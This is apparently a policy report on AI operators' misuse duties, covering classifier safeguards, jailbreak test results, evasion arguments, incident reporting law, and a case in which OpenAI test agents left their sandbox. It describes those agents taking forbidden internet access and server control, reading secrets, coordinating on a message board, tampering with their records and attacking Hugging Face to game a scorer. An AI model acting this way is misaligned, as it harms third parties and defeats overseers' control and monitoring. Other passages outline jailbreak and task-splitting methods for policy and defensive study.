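A case from May 2026 shows how people can exploit zero-retention services. Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide what the scientists wrote. Its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service, where investigators could read their activity. Anthropic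 banned the accounts, but the developers returned within days and the scientists continued to reach the models through partners with zero retention.

Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological abilities requires information about accounts and institutions, and at least basic monitoring through stored data. The case supports that view, but the investigation began with a classifier's block, which doesn't require stored data. An operator could reduce the monitoring gap left by zero retention by offering it only to customers who identify their end users, keep their own logs and agree to investigate when the operator reports an alert. Those terms could work for a hospital but not for a reseller that depends on hiding its users.

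Confidential computing, which can hide a model's weights from a cloud company, can also hide customers' prompts from the operator. Apple, for example, designed its Private Cloud Compute service so that its own staff can't read users' requests. An operator can still run a classifier inside the protected part of the chip and have it block a request or send out an alert. But reviewers couldn't read the conversation to check whether an alert was correct, and in the earlier illustration more than 99.9% of the first classifier's alerts were false. The operator would therefore have a much weaker basis for banning anyone.

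Stored conversations can also end up with people the user never expected. If a company that runs companion chatbots goes bankrupt, for example, its users' chats may be among its most valuable remaining assets, and whoever buys the business may want them too. Users who confided in the chatbot might then have to trust a company they didn't choose.

Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In 2025 a US judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order didn't affect business customers with zero retention, because OpenAI stored none of their chats.

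Monitoring even exposes people who never chose to use the operator's service. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. An engineer who believed he was using Moonshot's model entered internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies, all of which reached Anthropic. Anthropic later described the case publicly. The engineer hadn't agreed to any of this, though investigators couldn't have uncovered the forwarding without examining such requests.

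### How much monitoring to require

Operators and security researchers generally argue for more monitoring. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends that organisations watch AI applications for misuse, respond to it, and regularly audit their internal use of models. Google advises companies that sell access to models to look for signs of distillation. Anthropic argues that a classifier can't reliably judge a scientist's intentions from a technical question, because the same knowledge may help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

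Operators also have commercial reasons to monitor. They would look for distillation even without a legal duty, because it helps their competitors. They lose much less when a customer uses the model to defraud a pensioner. A monitoring duty would therefore make the most difference where the victims are third parties, and a regulator should be wary of an operator whose best detection tools all protect its own product.

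The case for less monitoring is that people tell these systems private things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that conversations with AI deserve legal protection like those with a doctor or lawyer, though he accepted exceptions for serious misuse. EU law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose. It also forbids governments to impose a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what users store or send, although how far that rule covers chatbots isn't settled. People who expect someone to read their words may also stop asking about an illness or a violent partner, an effect that threat reports don't measure.

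Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, some with potential military uses but most of them ordinary civilian science. Supporters of monitoring can argue that nobody would have found the worrying projects without stored data. Critics can reply that even in a search aimed at the most suspicious institutions, most of the scientists whose work Anthropic examined had done nothing dangerous.

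Resolving the disagreement over storing text requires knowing how much serious misuse operators can find only that way, and nobody has published a good estimate. An operator could produce one by recording whether the first lead in each serious case came from a live classifier, metadata, stored text or an outside tip. If stored text rarely provides the lead or the decisive evidence, the operator should keep less of it.

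Until such figures exist, the strictest monitoring should apply to the models and abilities that could do the most damage. For those, operators should keep conversations for a fixed period of about a month, let reviewers open them only after an alert, and log each access. Anthropic already does roughly this for its most capable models, so a comparable operator under a "highest achievable" duty would find it hard to argue that this is impossible. For weaker models, live checks and metadata would catch much of the large-scale abuse, and the operator could delete most conversations within days.

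## Blocking misuse, and whether it can be eliminated

Monitoring often identifies an offender only after the model has helped them, so an operator also needs safeguards that stop harmful requests as they arrive. In tests, the best safeguards block nearly all attempts to get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons while refusing few harmless requests. But skilled testers still get through. A duty to "eliminate" misuse would make every such success a breach, so anyone drafting such a duty needs to know whether better engineering could prevent them all.

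### Layers of safeguards

A developer can start before training, by removing dangerous material from the training data. A model that wasn't trained on instructions for making a nerve agent can't simply repeat them, and this remains true of a stolen copy. The protection is incomplete, because a capable model may work out missing steps from ordinary chemistry, and a customer can paste a document into a request. Some subjects are also hard to remove. A developer can leave out papers on a few dangerous viruses without much loss, but the knowledge needed to attack software is largely the same as the knowledge needed to write it.

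The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests. This stops many people who simply ask, but is much weaker against people who try to get round it. Operators therefore add classifiers, separate from the model, that check requests and answers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its classifiers. The company writes a list of rules, called a constitution, for what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons allow the model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help someone buy restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example requests and answers based on the rules, software rewords and translates them, and the company trains the classifiers on the results. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples. The output classifier scores the answer after every token,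 so it can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

Limits on tools and the number of requests reduce what people can do with a model that does help them. A model that can run programs and connect to other computers can carry out an attack itself, but if it can only write text, the user has to carry out the attack. An operator can reserve such tools for customers it has checked and cap the number of requests per hour. It can also send suspicious requests to a weaker model. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

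Account bans remove the person rather than the request. They depend on account-level detection and work best against people who need many answers.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much protection several of these layers add. They tested different versions of the service on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to defeat Anthropic's safeguards. A model without safety training gave harmful help in about 16% of cases, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and using classifiers on both input and output cut it to 0.5%. The 16% is probably so low because many testers had reworded their questions until even an unprotected model no longer gave a harmful answer.

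### How much the classifiers stop

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions on a subject. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work, nobody submitted a technique that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the service, which kept sending text for a moment after the classifier had flagged it. An operator therefore has to test the whole service as well as the classifier.

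The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it automatically, including on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds missing from its training data. It stopped more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations, about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Wrong refusals were more common for questions about chemistry. The human testers never attacked this version, so the prototype's record against them does not show that a system with such a low refusal rate would resist human attackers as well.

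In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested both on the same system and improved the design in stages. First they had the classifier read each answer together with the request, rather than separately. Then they added a light first check, which passes only suspicious exchanges to a fuller check that takes more computation. Finally they replaced the first check with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the model already produces while it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic on for the fuller check.

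The table compares the four systems. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions, and a jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Requests by testers | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output checks | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
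| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check followed by an expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe followed by an expensive check | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost figures compare the classifiers with one another, not with the cost of running the model. If the older system added about 24% to that cost, as in the 2025 study, the newest adds less than 1%. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason for a large operator to go without such classifiers.

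The evidence that the newest system is also the hardest to defeat is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk jailbreak, but one finding is little to base a comparison on. If this system were no better than the oldest, equally skilled testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk jailbreak in the number of requests made to the newest system. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

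The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, has had similar results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that finding them is getting harder. An expert needed about 40 times as long to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse as those of a model released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) says the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours, and attributes the increase to companies' work on safeguards rather than to more capable models. Across the models tested, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

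Operators don't protect against all harms equally. Davies reports that one model's safeguards took about five hours to defeat for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The first figure alone describes only the operator's strongest protection, so anyone judging compliance should ask for a separate time for each kind of harm, including common ones such as fraud.

Seven hours of an expert's time is also not much effort for a jailbreak that works repeatedly and can be passed on to others. The effort per successful use depends on how soon the operator notices and fixes the weakness. After a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 led to the export-control order of June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. At the end of June, Anthropic reported that nobody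 had found a universal jailbreak for the model, but the public had been able to use it for only about three days.

### When a harmful request looks harmless

A security tester and a criminal can use the same words to ask a model for a program that exploits a flaw in a mail server. If a safeguard can use only the request to decide, it has to treat both people alike, so the operator could stop every such criminal only by refusing every such tester too.

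In its published rules for Fable 5, Anthropic accepts the first premise, that such requests exist. It puts breaking into systems and writing exploits in a category of high-risk work that security professionals also do routinely. It says the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block this whole category until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

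The second premise, that the safeguard has only the text to go on, is weaker. An operator that has verified the tester's employer can treat the two requests differently, and the access programmes for cyber users depend on this kind of verification. But an approved tester can turn dishonest or lose control of a login, so verification reduces this kind of misuse but doesn't end it. Verification is also disproportionate for everyday abilities, since few people would accept identity checks for writing letters.

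### Splitting a task into parts

An operator could refuse every openly harmful question and still help someone do harm. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), by Glukhov and colleagues, argues that people can rebuild forbidden knowledge from permitted answers, because facts depend on one another and many have good and bad uses. The argument needs four premises:

1. The harmful task divides into parts.
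2. Each part has ordinary uses, so a safeguard that judges it alone will allow it.
3. No safeguard judges the parts together.
4. The person can combine the answers into something harmful.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can also split a task between several models. A strong model with good safeguards can do the difficult but innocent parts, and a weaker model with poor safeguards can do the easy but openly harmful ones. In the experiments, these combinations produced insecure code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative social media posts much more often than either model could alone. The strong model never had to give a harmful answer, so testing it alone would have shown nothing wrong.

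The third premise fails when one account sends all the parts to one operator, because the operator can monitor them together. It holds much better across services, where each operator sees only its own part unless another operator becomes suspicious and shares its findings. Nobody monitors the parts that a customer gives to a model running on their own computer.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the person and the task. Almost anyone can add a false link to a polite letter, but a novice who collects twenty harmless facts about chemistry may not know which ones matter or notice that one is wrong. Splitting a harmful task into harmless requests therefore helps people with some expertise most. An operator that refuses to put the pieces together still makes serious harm harder for everyone else.

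*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* recommends measuring how much a model's answers help someone work out dangerous information, rather than whether any single answer is dangerous. This is a better test, but a strict version would block many useful answers. The paper acknowledges that proper defences "will inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users".

### What a weaker filter cannot detect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove that some filters must fail. Their main theorem concerns filters that check a prompt before it reaches the model, and it rests on three assumptions:

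- Time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but nobody can solve it without a set amount of computing. Cryptographers have designs that they believe work this way.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't examine the model's weights or internal calculations while it works.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.

Given these assumptions, there is a model for which an attacker can write harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from harmless ones. In the proof, the attacker hides the harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't have enough to solve it.

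The theorem shows only that at least one model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues built theirs for the proof and describe its behaviour as contrived, so the result does not show that anyone can defeat a particular commercial service this way. They argue, however, that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone used one. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million from the digital currency network Ethereum through a flaw that people had considered theoretical.

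A separate theorem shows that a filter that checks answers can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, but only where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. Detailed instructions for a nerve agent are much easier to recognise as harmful, so the theorem matters less for the dangers that the strongest classifiers cover.

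The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but running one might double an operator's computing costs. It also doesn't apply to a filter that reads the model's internal state, such as the probe in Anthropic's newest system, so it doesn't settle whether such a probe works. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety alone. This is a reason to keep using them together with refusal training and probes.

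### Why "eliminate" is the wrong duty

These arguments show that an operator can't guarantee zero misuse while it serves the public, so it could be certain of meeting a zero-misuse requirement only by shutting down the service. Anthropic itself calls full resistance to jailbreaks "probably impossible". None of the arguments shows how much misuse has to remain, and the amount could be large or very small.

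Supporters of an absolute rule can answer that the law sometimes makes companies pay for harm they couldn't have prevented, which gives an operator a reason to keep reducing misuse. But this argument supports liability, under which the payment grows with the harm, rather than a duty that an operator either meets or breaches. If every operator is in breach, a regulator can't use the duty to tell a careful company from a careless one, and will probably enforce it only after a scandal.

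A better duty would cap how often attacks succeed in tests and how long successful attackers keep their accounts, and would set a minimum number of hours of expert work that a successful attack must take. The limits could be strict, and a regulator could tighten them as safeguards improve. How many tests an operator needs to show that it meets them is a question for compliance checking.

### Comparing two safeguards by the harm that remains

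An operator can estimate the remaining harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the harm from each success. Suppose 100 fraudsters each plan 100 attempts a year, and each success costs a victim $2,000. The operator also handles ten million harmless conversations a year, and a wrong refusal costs the user $5 in lost time. These figures are invented, except for the two refusal rates, which match those in Anthropic's studies.

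Safeguard A is a filter that lets 5% of attempts through but does nothing to find the people behind them. Safeguard B lets 10% through, but the operator bans each fraudster after an average of 20 attempts.

| Per year | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 10% |
| Successful frauds | 500 | 200 |
| Harm to victims | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
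| Harmless requests refused | 38,000 (0.38%) | 5,000 (0.05%) |
| Cost to harmless users | $190,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $1,190,000 | $425,000 |

Safeguard B's filter fails twice as often as A's, but B allows far less harm. A regulator that looked only at the share of attacks blocked would wrongly choose A. However, B's advantage depends on its bans keeping fraudsters out. If banned fraudsters came back and made all their planned attempts, B would allow 1,000 frauds and $2 million of harm. B allows less fraud than A only while the fraudsters average fewer than 50 attempts each.

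Quick bans do much less against someone who needs to succeed only once. Suppose ten people each make 100 attempts to get help with a weapon. To keep the chance of any success to about 1%, a safeguard could let through no more than one attempt in 100,000. Cunningham and colleagues' testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 requests, but even that rate may not be low enough. A person who has found a jailbreak can use it again at once, so successes come in clusters.

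Building a weapon also takes many steps, which can help the defender. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process needs ten detailed answers and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. With a universal jailbreak, the chances are not independent, because a technique that works for the first step probably works for the rest. Operators are therefore right to treat universal jailbreaks as far more serious than ones that work on a single question.

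Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with other companies that makes this distinction for cyber jailbreaks. Each level, from 0 to 4, is several times more serious than the one below. The score rises if the technique takes attackers further beyond their existing tools, works for more tasks, takes less effort to use, or is easier for others to find. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have rated as serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would rate 0 now because every security scanner detects it. A duty could set a repair deadline for each level, so that operators fix the worst jailbreaks first.

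### How much time the safeguards buy

Safeguards on a hosted model matter less once people can download a model that does the same things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between hosted and downloadable models on a general index of ability. As of 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better downloadable model appears. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared only models that the public can use, so companies' private models may be further ahead.

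The gap seems longer for hacking. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI). In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put an earlier version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has started to widen again.

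Attackers who switch to a downloadable model give up little besides the newest abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, but AISI also reported that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent downloadable models. Price doesn't deter attackers from switching either, since one long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 to run on the comparable Claude models and an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2.

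In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with Western security agencies that nobody can now keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. That is probably true of any particular ability about six months after it emerges. But new abilities keep appearing in hosted models first, so the most dangerous ones at any moment are still behind safeguards.

The benefit of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Anthropic gave its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, about five months before GLM-5.3 became available to everyone. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Finding a flaw helps only if someone repairs it and users install the repair. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3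 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A head start of several months therefore helps much more with software that updates within days than with a factory controller that its owner replaces every 20 years.

Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability postpones harm and can give defenders time to reduce it. Suppose an ability adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. Its expected harm is $100 million a year, so a five-month delay saves about $42 million. If defenders also use those months to halve the danger permanently, they save another $50 million every year afterwards. The work done during the delay can soon save more than the delay itself, which is a good reason to give trusted defenders access while the safeguards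 still hold.

### The cost of refusing legitimate users

Even a 0.05% refusal rate would mean 50,000 refusals a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Since serious misuse is rare, nearly all of the refused conversations would be harmless. The burden falls mostly on chemists, biologists and programmers whose ordinary work resembles an attack.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones, and calls this zone a "safety margin". A minor jailbreak may then unlock only the harmless requests inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

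A wide margin can also harm security. If a hospital's programmer can't get help with a flaw, it may go unfixed, or the programmer may turn to a downloadable model with weak safeguards that no operator monitors for misuse. Operators can reduce these harms by passing blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, and by giving vetted professionals wider access.

Companies should also relax a safeguard when people can get the same help from other models. Anthropic already does this to some extent. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but is more lenient about flaws those models can find. This reasoning is weaker for biological weapons. Some people who would misuse a chatbot won't manage to set up a downloaded model, and the potential harm is so great that stopping even a few of them can justify refusing many harmless questions.

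## Responding to a breach or a harmful use

Some attacks will succeed whatever an operator does, and the damage depends partly on how quickly the operator responds. Most of an ordinary company's plan for a break-in also works for AI, with two important exceptions. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen card. Because all customers share a hosted model, withdrawing it to stop one offender also cuts off everyone else.

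### When someone has reached the weights or the systems around them

A response usually starts with an alert, such as unusual traffic from a machine that holds weights. Staff have to confirm that the alert is real, but they shouldn't wait for certainty before acting. In the earlier example of a service that sends out 16 megabits per second, a thief could take a useful copy of the weights in 14 hours.

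The operator then contains the intrusion by disconnecting the affected machines and suspending the accounts the intruder used. In an ordinary break-in, a security team sometimes watches the intruder for a few days to learn how far he has got. This is rarely wise when he is close to model weights, because the operator can't take back anything the intruder copies in the meantime.

Containment may mean taking the whole model offline. An operator can limit the disruption by keeping an older model ready on separate machines and practising the switch. It should also decide in advance who may order the shutdown, because an on-call engineer may well hesitate to cut off every customer.

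Responders next replace every key and password the intruder could have seen, including any customer API keys. New encryption keys protect the operator's copies of the weights, but not a copy the intruder has already decrypted.

Before anyone wipes or rebuilds a machine, responders should save its memory, disks and logs somewhere the intruder can't reach. They also have to suspend automatic deletion. If the operator deletes logs after 30 days and discovers a theft five weeks after it began, the logs from when it began are already gone.

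The operator then notifies authorities, customers and business partners. If a cloud company runs the model, its contract should require it to tell the developer immediately, because the developer may have the legal duty to report. Finally, engineers fix the flaw, rebuild the machines from clean copies and check that nobody has altered the weights.

If someone steals a model's weights, the operator should plan as if it had published the model without any safeguards. It can tell governments what the model can do and ask websites to remove copies. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the operator can give defenders early access to it so they can find those flaws before the thief does.

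### Who has to hear about it, and when

California requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour

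New York's amended act uses much the same definition but sets a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states also have a 24-hour rule for emergencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The EU's code of practice sets separate deadlines for different kinds of harm, starting when the company learns of its model's involvement. The GDPR adds a deadline for breaches of personal data, which operators' logs usually contain.

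| Text | What triggers a report | How soon | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
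| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| California and New York | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk to them is high |

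The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois' law also covers incident reporting. An operator should take the reporting trigger and deadline from the Illinois statute itself, because otherwise similar laws can differ, as New York's much shorter deadline shows.

A New York incident report can be short. According to IRMI, an insurance research publisher, it includes the date of the incident, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents.

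### One theft under three sets of rules

Suppose a large Californian developer has signed the EU code and sells its model in Europe and New York. In March 2027 it finds that someone has copied the model's weights. The table counts days from the first alert.

| Day | What the company learns | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone copied the weights | Report by day 6 | No report | No report |
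| 3 | The thief also copied European users' prompts | GDPR report by day 6 | No report under SB 53 | No report under the RAISE Act |
| 24 | Criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital, and a patient died | Report the death by day 34 | Report by day 39 | Report by day 27 |
| 25 | The same group is about to attack a second hospital | Update the earlier reports | Tell an appropriate authority by day 26 | Tell an appropriate authority by day 26 |

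The European authorities know about the theft for more than three weeks while these laws leave the two US states uninformed. The states could have used that time to warn hospitals. The New York legislature's earlier text was broader and, according to the National Law Review, made theft of weights reportable in itself.

Even on day 24, the company's lawyers might argue about whether the theft "results in" the death. The stolen model arguably made no difference if the criminals could have carried out the attack as well with one that anyone can download. Investigators may need months to settle that, far longer than any of the deadlines allow. A sensible operator would send all three authorities the same short notice by day 6, whether or not each law requires it, and correct it later.

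### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran many copies of them as agents, with the usual safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Both companies had to respond as they would to any other breach, even though no thief or malicious customer was involved.

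OpenAI staff had several earlier chances to intervene, according to the company's technical report. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

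Cyber tests resumed on 7 July on a rebuilt server. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a fairly complete response. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and informed law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company improved its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

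At that point Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Agents also regained administrator access that day with key material left over from the earlier break-in, which shows why responders have to replace every exposed key.

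On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI had locked down the weights of the models involved by 23 July, but it found another version from the same family on 29 July and shut that down too. To contain a model quickly, an operator needs an up-to-date list of every copy.

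The problem in June and early July was how people handled alerts, more than a lack of alerts. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't grasp its significance in early July. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who responds and who can stop a test. Those rules would have helped on 27 June if the person on call had had a clear trigger and the authority to act on it.

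### What the public learned, and when

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models, including an unreleased one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face. A week later it clarified that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face also made corrections. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it revised the stated length of the attack and cleared outside organisations that it had wrongly connected with OpenAI's test.

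Corrections like these are normal, and a company that waited until it had every detail right would warn people too late. But a first notice should separate what investigators have confirmed from what they suspect, especially when it names other organisations.

OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report confirmed the company hadn't known about the break-in until a week after it happened. The report didn't include the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, so outsiders couldn't judge how much those instructions had contributed.

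On the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an inquiry it had carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work from 7 to 13 July, including the agents' written reasoning.

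They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected the account of the agents' motive. The agents already had a way to produce the test's answers, and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own response (Greenblatt, 2026). METR took no payment, and its findings on the agents' behaviour are probably the best available. The public still relies mainly on OpenAI's own account to judge whether the company responded well.

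### Whether the law required a report

California's law didn't oblige OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody died or was injured, and there was no catastrophe on the scale the law describes. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

It is less clear that the exclusion for tests applies. It appears only in the part of the definition about models that deceive their developer, and it covers tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. Agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. But Greenblatt reports that they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A regulator would also have to show that the behaviour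 materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for not reporting, but the exclusion for tests only weakly supports it.

KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) nevertheless sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states about the intrusion.

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta called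 the attack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

The figure of 80 is an allegation, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. In late July OpenAI said its review so far had found nothing else as severe or as large. The suit shows that an operator can meet every reporting deadline and still face a claim under much older law. OpenAI voluntarily published a list of warnings it missed, and that list may become evidence against it. Other companies may respond by publishing less, so a court or legislature that wants candid reports should consider lower penalties for companies that disclose promptly.

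### Sharing information between companies

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence but did not connect the two parts until they compared credentials on 20 July. If they had compared lists of suspicious accounts and server names on 17 July, they might have found the connection before the second break-in at OpenAI on 19 July.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked dedicated systems for sharing threat and incident information second in importance among the improvements they considered, and shared response plans third for cost-effectiveness. Even a small amount of data can be useful, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, fingerprints of malicious files and identifiers of stolen keys. A company can send these within hours without revealing customers' conversations, and leave its analysis of what went wrong for later.

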